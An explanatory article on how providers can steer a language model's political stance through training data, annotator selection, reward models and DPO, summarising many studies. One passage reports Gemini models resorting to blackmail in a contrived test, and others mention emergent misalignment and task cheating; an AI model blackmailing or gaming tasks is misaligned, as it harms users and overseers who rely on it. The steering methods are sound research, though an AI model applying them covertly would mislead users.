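# How AI providers can steer a model's viewpoint through preference data, annotators and reward models

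## How judgements about answers become a model's behaviour

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gains most of its knowledge in the first phase of training, when it learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything that follows, and is meant to shape how the model answers. The provider, the company that develops the model and offers it to users, does much of this work with judgements about answers. It gives the model replies to imitate and rewards replies that people or other models have rated highly. These judgements may concern clarity, tone or safety, but when the prompts touch on contested questions, they can also change the model's stance, meaning whether its answers support a position, oppose it or stay neutral.

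### From predicting text to answering questions

Without post-training, a model continues a text instead of replying to it. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider teaches the model to reply by assembling prompts with good answers and training the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting one token after another, as in pretraining, but normally only the answer's tokens count toward the error. It therefore learns whatever the answers have in common, including any stance they share. At this stage the provider chooses the prompts, who or what writes the answers, and which examples to discard.

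An example answer shows the model what to say but not what to avoid. A preference pair shows both, by giving one prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). The marking is often done by an annotator, a person paid to rate, rank or write answers. Comparisons are also easier to get than good examples because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert remarks in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. The provider's choice of which answers to compare matters for viewpoint, because the annotator can't reward or penalise a stance if both answers take the same side.

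Much recent post-training uses neither example answers nor preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes training in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests. No program can check whether an answer about abortion takes the right side, so a provider who wants to influence stances will mainly use example answers and preferences. Researchers have measured how stances shift during training on both. Training with program-checked outcomes can also affect stances, because every stage changes the same parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output.

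The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT later used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the preference stage, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Annotators then preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the supervised and final runs together took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. A few dozen people and a small amount of additional computation were therefore enough to change the model's behaviour across a wide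 range of tasks.

Training recipes have since grown longer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model trained in eight stages: supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples, six rounds of training for skills such as reasoning, coding and search, and a final round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model against a score that reflects people's preferences. The team put RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to game. They commissioned no new annotation, and their example answers come from 17 public datasets, several of which contain text by other developers' models. A provider that works this way chooses among judgements others have already made, and may adopt their leanings too.

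### From comparisons to a score

Annotators cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so the provider trains a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the judgements. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

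P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.2 gives 55%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score therefore doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. This widens the gap between two answers' scores when nearly all annotators pick the same answer and closes it when they split evenly.

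A single score combines many influences. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison. A preference for one political stance affects the score in the same way as a preference for short answers, and the score alone does not show which of them produced it. When annotators disagree, the score is also some compromise between their judgements.

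According to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the provider makes four kinds of decision at this point. It selects the annotators, writes their instructions (or guidelines), decides how to validate their work, and decides how to combine several people's judgements of the same answer. One way to validate the work is to compare it with gold labels, which are judgements the provider has fixed in advance. Ouyang and colleagues say openly that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its annotators, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia; of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room; and of the customers whose prompts supplied the data. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

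### From a score to a new model

In reinforcement learning the model writes answers to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, the model can drift toward text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on a single high-scoring reply. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both reasons for the usual remedy, a KL penalty. It ties the new model to a reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. Training then maximises

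average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

To compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, divide each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over the new model's answers. The result is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. The provider sets the penalty's strength, β, and a higher β keeps the model closer to where it started. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used such a penalty in 2026.

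The best possible solution to this problem has a short formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each answer, on the condition that all probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the reference probability, plus the reward divided by β, plus a constant. In other words,

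new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. In a comparison of two answers Z drops out, and what remains is a rule about odds: the new odds are the old odds times exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose that a model always takes one of two stances on some question, support or oppose, and that every answer in support earns 0.2 more reward than every answer against. Let β be 0.1. The odds of support then rise by a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.1), which is e², or about 7.4. A model that supported the position half the time goes from odds of 1 to odds of 7.4, a share of 88%. A model that supported it 10% of the time goes from odds of 1/9 to odds of 0.82, a share of only 45%. The same calculation with other values of β gives:

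| β | Factor on the odds | From 50% | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

The starting model thus limits what a given reward can do. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score. An investigator can also learn little from a reward gap without knowing β and the starting share. The preference stage cannot be assessed alone, because its effect depends on earlier training. If supervised fine-tuning has already raised a stance from 10% to 50%, the later reward raises it to 88%, rather than the 45% it would have reached from 10%.

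By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model would learn the example's lead of 0.2 from annotators who picked the supporting answer 55% of the time. This slim majority turns an evenly divided model into one that takes the majority's side in 88% of its answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) states that, at the optimum, the reference model's odds are multiplied by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, the power is ten. An evenly divided model would end up with the same split as its annotators only if β were 1.

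### DPO as a shortcut

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If the best model for a given reward is the reference model tilted by that reward, then one can read the reward off the two models' probabilities:

reward = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not the answer, so it cancels out of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' rewards. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of the annotator's choice in terms of the language model itself, so training can raise that probability directly. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger steps for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

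*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO needs less computation than the standard reinforcement-learning method, partly because it generates no new answers during training. DPO can also change a text's sentiment, which is similar to stance but not the same. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the standard method did.

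DPO uses no separate reward model, so investigators have one less thing to examine. They can still study the preference pairs, β and the reference model, and anyone with access to both the trained model and the reference model can calculate the implied reward for any two answers to the same prompt. The choice between DPO and its many variants probably matters less than it seems, and Lambert judges it far less important than the initial model and the data.

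### How close real training comes to the optimum

Actual training may fall well short of the result the formula describes. Chen and colleagues measured how often four openly available chat models gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Perfect training would have achieved this for 73% to 99% of pairs, taking the median over a range of values of β. The actual figures were 40% to 54%, with shortfalls of 19 to 59 percentage points. In further experiments, DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly, which fits the arithmetic above showing that the starting point is hard to overcome. The models were small by present standards, and the test measured the probability of exact wordings rather than stances, so the figures should not be applied to current chatbots.

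Training can also miss its target in other ways. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies pass-or-fail rewards, predicts that with a small β a model may collapse onto a narrow set of answers if it cannot represent the ideal solution exactly. Lambert writes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one more sharply, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data. The formula is therefore a good guide to which quantities matter, but it cannot replace testing the finished model.

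### Slant, steering and text supplied at the time of the question

Slant is a measured lean in a model's answers toward one side, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering means deliberate choices in training that push a model toward a viewpoint. Either can occur without the other. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked a simple question about a cannonball and a pumpkin, it listed possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspected that their guidelines, which told annotators to reward epistemic humility, had caused more hedging than they intended. On a political question, a similar side effect could be a slant that nobody had steered the model toward. A provider may also steer a model with little effect, as in the 1% column of the table.

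An outsider can measure a slant in a model's answers, but establishing steering requires records of the provider's choices, such as guidelines, gold labels and the rules for selecting pairs. Outsiders rarely see these records. According to Lambert, laboratories normally keep annotators' instructions private, and the link from training data to behaviour remains largely unaudited.

Some influences on an answer involve no training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider, or a business using the model, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Web search adds the text of retrieved pages to the same input. Both can change what the model writes about a contested question, but only while the text is in the input. They don't change the model's parameters, whereas a slant from training stays with the model wherever it runs. People were already confusing the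 two in 2023, when chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Many observers blamed too much RLHF, whereas Lambert holds that deployment settings such as the system prompt played a part. For anyone who suspects a trained slant, a useful first step is therefore to repeat the test with the system prompt removed and search switched off, where the provider allows it.

The choices that involve training usually come in this order. A provider selects the prompts and answers the model will learn from, then the people who will judge the answers. It writes guidelines for these annotators, checks their work and removes those whose judgements it does not accept. It trains a reward model on the remaining judgements, or replaces some or all of the annotators with written principles and an AI judge, a language model that rates answers. Then it tests the finished model and, if it finds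 a slant, tries to trace it to an earlier step.

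## Selecting the prompts and answers the model learns from

Before anyone judges an answer, the provider chooses which questions are used in training and which answers the model can learn from. These choices can slant a model even if every example is true. One dataset about energy might contain only accurate answers about wind farms standing idle in calm weather, and another only accurate answers about deaths from coal smoke. The slant comes from which questions appear, which facts the answers put first and what tone they take.

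Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They assembled 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Every claim had research support and every dose was within the range researchers had studied, but the answers stressed whatever favoured the product and ended by urging the reader to buy it. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the model's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. In another test, they rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the tone of a wellness magazine without changing the content, and the score fell to 0.58.

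### Which topics to include

Political text makes up a small share of post-training data, but it can be more one-sided than the political text in pretraining data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify documents from open training datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They could follow every stage only for Olmo 3, whose developer also publishes its post-training data. In a sample of about 145,000 of its supervised fine-tuning examples, 3,289 leaned left and 523 leaned right, a ratio of 6.3 to 1. The ratio was 4.5 to 1 in the preference data, and between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining data of Olmo 3 and two other model families. Political text made up about 2.5% of the post-training datasets and about 5.4% of the pretraining datasets.

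They also compared the stances in the data with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88 across the models and reached 0.96 for Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the fine-tuning data determined the model's stances, because Olmo 3 already had a correlation of 0.91 or more with its pretraining data, and all the datasets lean the same way on each issue. A model that had acquired its stances entirely in pretraining would show much the same correlation with the later data. Ceron and colleagues describe their finding as an association, not a cause. The ratios aren't evidence of steering either, since a provider who collects examples of cooking advice, coding help and essay writing will also collect some political ones, with whatever lean their writers had.

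A provider who checks only the mix of tasks will overlook which topics the prompts cover. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, labelled the prompts in five open preference datasets by kind of task. Requests for information made up between 37% and 51% of the prompts in each dataset except one that contains only code. A question about immigration policy and one about photosynthesis could both fall into that category.

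### Who or what writes the answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances repeatedly during post-training. Their 550 test questions cover 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and are based on prompts written by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to get the model's stance on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the ratings by hand and found 92% agreement.

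The team took Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, all of which had only been pretrained, and trained them on one of two popular datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 tasks and answers, which another OpenAI model had generated from 175 examples written by people. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular opinions in mind.

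The two datasets nevertheless differ in stance. Among the examples closest to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, and the models shifted toward the most common stance in their training data. On immigration, training on WildChat made the smaller Llama model's answers 38 percentage points more neutral. Training on Alpaca made them 15 points more supportive and left neutrality almost unchanged. The shift toward neutrality was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps.

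Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals and 38% discussed the question in a balanced way. A model trained on these examples learns to decline questions, as GPT-3.5 often did, which is different from learning to weigh both sides.

Supervised fine-tuning also appears to strongly affect safety behavior in at least one large commercial model. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind research note by Engels and colleagues, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only pretraining and Gemini's supervised fine-tuning. The two sets of models scored very similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on programming tasks and ethical dilemmas. The team does not extend the result to other model families, and none of the tests concerned political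 stances.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, varied who wrote the answers. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, each time with answers from a different source. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, as other Gemini models do. These habits did not persist when the answers came from Olmo 3's own dataset, which two unrelated models had written. A third habit, showing negative emotion when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong, depended more on the prompts than on who answered them.

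The team then looked for the examples responsible. Prompts for which an answer mentioned a date made up 7% of the set. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts removed the doubts about the date, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team got the same results for blackmail with the 5% of prompts that led to role play. The model apparently learned enough from the remaining answers to behave the same way. The team did not test whether political leanings spread like this. If they do, a provider who finds a slant cannot rely on deleting the political examples and may have to replace their answers with ones from another source.

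### Which pairs to keep

In preference training, providers also choose which pairs of answers to train on. They often discard pairs that look mislabelled, and a reward model is an easy way to find them. Djuhera and colleagues had an independent reward model score both answers in each pair, and in four of the five datasets its scores matched the recorded choice for only 70% to 80% of pairs. They used these scores, along with ratings of the prompts, to build a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. The benchmarks cover subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and code, so a change in stance could go unnoticed. A reward model with a political lean would tend to flag pairs in which the annotator had preferred the other side, and filtering on its scores would remove them.

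The remaining pairs can teach a stance directly only if the chosen and rejected answers differ enough in stance, a difference Bhatia and colleagues call the value gap. A pair in which both answers favour more immigration may teach the model to organise its answers better, but it does not train the model to change its stance.

The team measured this gap in two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found it very small in most pairs. They then trained their fine-tuned models further on about 61,000 pairs from each dataset, using DPO, PPO (proximal policy optimization, the standard reinforcement-learning method) and SimPO (simple preference optimization). SimPO resembles DPO but uses no reference model. It scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

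Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this training changed the models' stances little or not at all, but their results for UltraFeedback vary by training method. Support for action on climate change rose by 1 point under DPO, 20 under PPO and 27 under SimPO.

### Which answer to mark as chosen

To test the effect of a large value gap, the team built a dataset with one. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets and had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the dataset, marking every supporting answer as chosen in one and every opposing answer as chosen in the other. Both versions contain the same text, so a reader who saw the answers without the marks could not tell which position the training would favor.

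The table shows how many percentage points this training moved two models toward the chosen stance after supervised fine-tuning on WildChat. Each figure is an average over the 11 topics in the paper's appendix.

| Method | Llama 3 3B, support chosen | Llama 3 3B, opposition chosen | Qwen3 4B, support chosen | Qwen3 4B, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| DPO | +42 | +49 | +44 | +23 |
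| SimPO | +17 | +1 | +15 | 0 |

Under DPO, the marks alone could make a largely neutral model strongly favor either side. On abortion, the Llama model became 84 points more supportive in one run and 90 points more opposed in the other. When the team trained Qwen to oppose action on climate change, support fell by 37 points but opposition rose by only 8, because most of the lost support shifted to neutrality. An auditor who measured only opposition would therefore have missed most of the effect.

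According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strengthens a stance that the model already tends to take but moves it only partway toward one that it rarely takes. This describes Qwen's averages well but not Llama's, since training for opposition moved Llama further than training for support on 6 of the 11 topics. The example in the paper's text says that support for immigration rose by 0.46 after training for opposition, but this appears to be an error, since the appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06.

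The value gap explains the DPO results well. DPO raised support for immigration by 2 points on UltraFeedback and by 53 on the synthetic pairs. The gap explains the results of the other two methods less well. If both sets of figures come from the same Llama model, as the text suggests, PPO raised support by 11 points on UltraFeedback and not at all on the synthetic pairs, while SimPO raised it by 18 points on UltraFeedback and 15 on the synthetic pairs. Ordinary pairs can therefore shift stances even when the two answers hardly differ in stance. One possible reason is that annotators prefer an answer to a refusal, and a model that stops refusing has to write something about immigration.

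The experiment also doesn't establish which method is most powerful. The team followed published recommendations for each one, so DPO ran at a learning rate (the size of each training step) 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. This difference could explain part of DPO's lead, and the team's reported checks vary β and SimPO's margin but not the learning rate. PPO did shift stances after supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, by 37 points toward opposition on immigration. That figure is doubtful, though, because the appendix gives identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen models in every cell, probably through a copying error.

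The paper's description of β also needs correcting. It says that a smaller β keeps a DPO-trained model closer to the reference model, but the formula for the KL-penalised optimum implies the opposite. Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller β allowed larger shifts under PPO. Unless DPO behaved in a way its theory does not predict, the paper's sentence has the direction reversed.

### Models that researchers trained to lean

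Researchers have shown that training on openly political examples can move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make three versions of GPT-3.5. LeftWingGPT learned from magazines such as *The New Yorker*, books by authors such as Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had generated (34,434 passages, 7.6 million tokens). RightWingGPT learned from *National Review*, authors such as Thomas Sowell, and generated right-leaning answers (31,848 passages, 6.8 million tokens). DepolarizingGPT learned from text mostly related to a think tank that tries to combine left-wing and right-wing ideas (14,293 passages, 17.1 million tokens).

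Rozado then gave the models 11 political orientation tests, most of them popular online quizzes. The first two models moved in the intended directions and the third ended up closer to the centre. These tests make a model pick from fixed answers, so they are weak evidence of what it would write when asked an open question. Rozado also tested 24 ordinary chat models, most of which came out left of centre, and five models without post-training, which came out near the centre. The five models often answered incoherently, and random answers also land near the centre, so Rozado calls the comparison inconclusive on whether post-training created the lean and warns against reading it as evidence of deliberate steering.

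In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on both example answers and preference pairs. They took right-leaning posts from the social network Truth Social and left-leaning ones from Reddit. A larger Llama model filtered the posts and wrote a prompt for each, producing 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. The larger model also wrote opposed answers to form preference pairs, 2,800 pairs for the right-leaning version and 2,300 for the left-leaning one. Training changed only a small set of added parameters and ran on a single graphics processor.

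Both kinds of data moved the models in the intended direction on a political quiz and in scores assigned by GPT-4. Training on the posts without prompts worked poorly. The GPT-4 scores are based on only five questions, two of them identical, so the study shows that such training is feasible but doesn't measure its effect precisely. One of its preference pairs shows that an example can be slanted without mentioning any policy. The prompt is a question about how the model makes sure its sources are credible. The chosen answer relies on outlets such as Fox News and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, while the rejected answer relies on outlets such as *The New York Times* and the BBC.

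### Whether training on one topic changes others

In those studies, both the training examples and the tests were about politics. Graham and colleagues instead used training examples about economics and tested GPT-4.1 on subjects the examples never touched, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. They wrote three sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions, one right-leaning, one left-leaning and one balanced, all in dry academic prose and all factually defensible. The right-leaning examples moved the model's answers to the right in most categories, and the left-leaning ones moved them to the left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The balanced examples also moved the model somewhat to the right, so a provider cannot assume that a dataset it considers balanced will leave a model's stances unchanged.

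Data that a business could plausibly use had nearly as strong an effect. Training on 62 slanted questions and answers about matters such as pricing and investment shifted the model about three-quarters as far as the economics sets did. Fifty answers that traced individual workplace complaints to structural causes moved it to the left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. When the team asked non-leading questions about various groups of people, the model trained on right-leaning economics answers gave extreme responses 28% of the time, while the original model never did. Except for one model trained on false health claims, all the trained models stayed within one percentage point of their original scores on a standard mathematics test, so a routine check of ability would not have revealed the changes.

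The effect was weaker in another model and when the training data was mixed. In Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, the rightward shift was about a fifth as large as in GPT-4.1, and the leftward shift was about half as large. When the team mixed the economics examples with an equal number of generic ones, the leftward shift fell by about half and the rightward shift remained significant in only 2 of 10 categories. A provider's full training mix may contain millions of other examples, which would probably dilute a small slanted set much further, but a test with equal parts can't show how much further. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a business that adapts a finished model with a few hundred examples than about the provider's main training run.

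Interest in this kind of spread grew out of work on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2026, after training models to write code with security holes. Graham and colleagues write that other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks, in reasoning models, and through reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning. Harmless material can also have surprising effects. For example, training on outdated bird names changed how a model presented itself more broadly.

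A common explanation is that the model infers what sort of person would write such answers and then takes on that character elsewhere. Researchers have identified features inside models that correspond to such characters and help cause the effect. Evidence also suggests that a model learns a broad change of character more easily than a narrow exception. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, examples written in the voice of a snobbish professor of classical music made GPT-4.1 more right-wing on some subjects and more left-wing on the environment. This fits the explanation, since one might expect that mix of views from such a person. Other results look more like word association. For example, the models with right-leaning training also tended to choose the right turn at a fork in the road.

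This makes spread hard to predict in detail. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained to favour coastal sports teams and the other southern ones. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The two models' answers to nine political questions diverged, but it is unclear why they differed in the ways they did.

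### How a slant shows in the data

The most direct check is to count stances. An investigator can select the examples on a contested topic, have a language model classify each as supporting, opposing or neutral, and compare the totals. For preference data, the investigator has to compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones. A dataset in which nine answers in ten lean left does not directly shift the model's stance if the chosen and rejected answers lean left equally. Given the refusals in WildChat, it also makes sense to separate neutral examples that decline to answer from those that discuss several sides.

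Counting finds only what the investigator thought to look for. It would probably miss the pair about credible sources, and it would certainly miss a set of economics answers that changes a model's views on crime. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that doesn't require investigators to decide in advance what to look for. The method represents the difference between the two answers in each pair as numbers. It then finds the ways answers typically differ using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks these numbers down into a limited set of recurring features. People can read and name these features. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen.

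The features and their weights both matter for tracing a slant. The features show which preferences a dataset can measure, and this depends on how the provider selected the pairs. The weights show which preferences the annotators expressed. In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that people tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. After the team reversed the labels on the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance. The same kind of analysis could reveal a preference for one political side if the paired answers differ politically.

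*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that turns a set of recorded choices into plain-language principles that would explain them, then has AI judges test how well the principles account for the data. An investigator can read the principles for signs of bias. However, a principle that predicts the choices may not be the one the annotators had in mind. If the left-leaning answers in a dataset also happen to be the longer ones, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the left-leaning answer" will fit equally well. Only pairs in which the longer answer is not the left-leaning one can distinguish between the two principles.

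Investigators who have only the finished model can sometimes recover part of this information. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject changes a model's internal activity in ways that reveal that subject.

A provider can also preview a dataset's effect before training on it by putting a few examples in a prompt. Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and asked it about other subjects. Its answers usually shifted in the same direction as the trained model's, but much less. A preview that shows no change is weaker evidence, because when the team tried the same thing with the insecure code from the *Nature* study, the prompted model did not show the broad misbehaviour that training on that code produces.

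## Choosing who judges the answers

Bhatia and colleagues turned a largely neutral model toward either side of a question by changing only which answer in each pair was marked as preferred. In ordinary preference training, annotators make those choices. A provider can therefore influence a model's stance by choosing the annotators, even if it never changes the prompts or answers.

### How providers recruit and screen annotators

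OpenAI's account of InstructGPT remains one of the most detailed public descriptions of this step. The company found candidates through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a training data supplier, and gave them a four-part screening test. Candidates first flagged sensitive text, which OpenAI defined as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality, and wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI used this last question to get a varied team because it could not legally hire people by demographic group.

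The researchers had done the flagging and ranking tasks themselves, and they scored candidates by how often their answers matched the researchers' own. They aimed for at least 75% agreement on both tasks and a grade of 6 for the written answers, but made the final selection subjectively.

Such a test selects people partly for their resemblance to the researchers. How much it selects for political resemblance depends on the test items. Suppose a candidate agrees with the researchers on 80% of ordinary comparisons but only 20% of politically contested ones. If 7% of the comparisons are contested, the candidate agrees on 76% overall and passes. If 20% are contested, the candidate agrees on 68% and fails, while someone who shares the researchers' politics still gets 80%. An investigator therefore needs to see the test items as well as the cutoff.

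To test whether their results depended on their choice of annotators, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. These annotators also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. They agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, against 73% for the screened annotators, so screening had apparently not made the team more uniform. The researchers also divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

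For everyday requests, then, different groups of contractors seem to make similar choices. The tests are weaker evidence about contested questions, since only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinions and 1.1% for a moral judgement. If a reward model predicted the left-out group's choices well on summaries but badly on abortion, its overall accuracy would barely fall. To save money, OpenAI also had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so on a rare topic the data could contain just one person's opinion.

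Other developers and researchers have selected annotators for agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard criteria, agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers pick out high-agreement annotators as "super raters". When a question has a correct answer, both criteria help remove careless annotators. On a contested question, the first favours whichever view is most common among the candidate annotators, and the second favours the experts' own views.

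### What companies have disclosed since

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of the information about annotators dates from 2022 and 2023.

Anthropic's approach in 2022 was almost the reverse of OpenAI's. It recruited experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, kept the most prolific, and did not filter them by agreement. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit, hoping to get varied data. Even without an agreement test, the pool was not broad. All of the workers lived in the United States, 68% were White and more than 70% had been to university.

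For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta tested candidate annotators partly on whether their judgement matched its guidelines for sensitive topics. These tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Meta did not disclose how many people it hired or anything about their backgrounds. In its report on the first Gemini models, Google said it considered gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not specify whether these included preference data.

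Chalkidis found no further information on hiring for OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and none for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says only that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. None of the disclosures Chalkidis quotes covers annotators' political views, so outsiders cannot compare the annotators' politics with the public's.

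### Models trained on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether different people's ratings produce different models. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers from a shared set of 1,761 on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings in all. The prompts concerned gender and came from existing tests of bias and harmful behaviour. The researchers generated the answers with an open model without safety filtering so that participants would see plenty of objectionable ones.

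The team then took equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives and used DPO to train one model on each set. They did the same for women and men and for White and Black participants, and repeated everything with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and in a check it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

| Groups | Difference in ratings | Difference between trained models |
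|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated emotional awareness 27% higher | Liberal-trained models scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness |
| Women and men | Men rated toxicity 18% lower | Female-trained models scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated emotional awareness 44% higher | White-trained models scored 4.7 points higher on emotional awareness |

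The percentages come from a regression that accounts for participants' other characteristics. Because the regression uses odds, the percentages probably describe how much likelier one group was to give a higher rating, and they can't be compared with the points in the last column.

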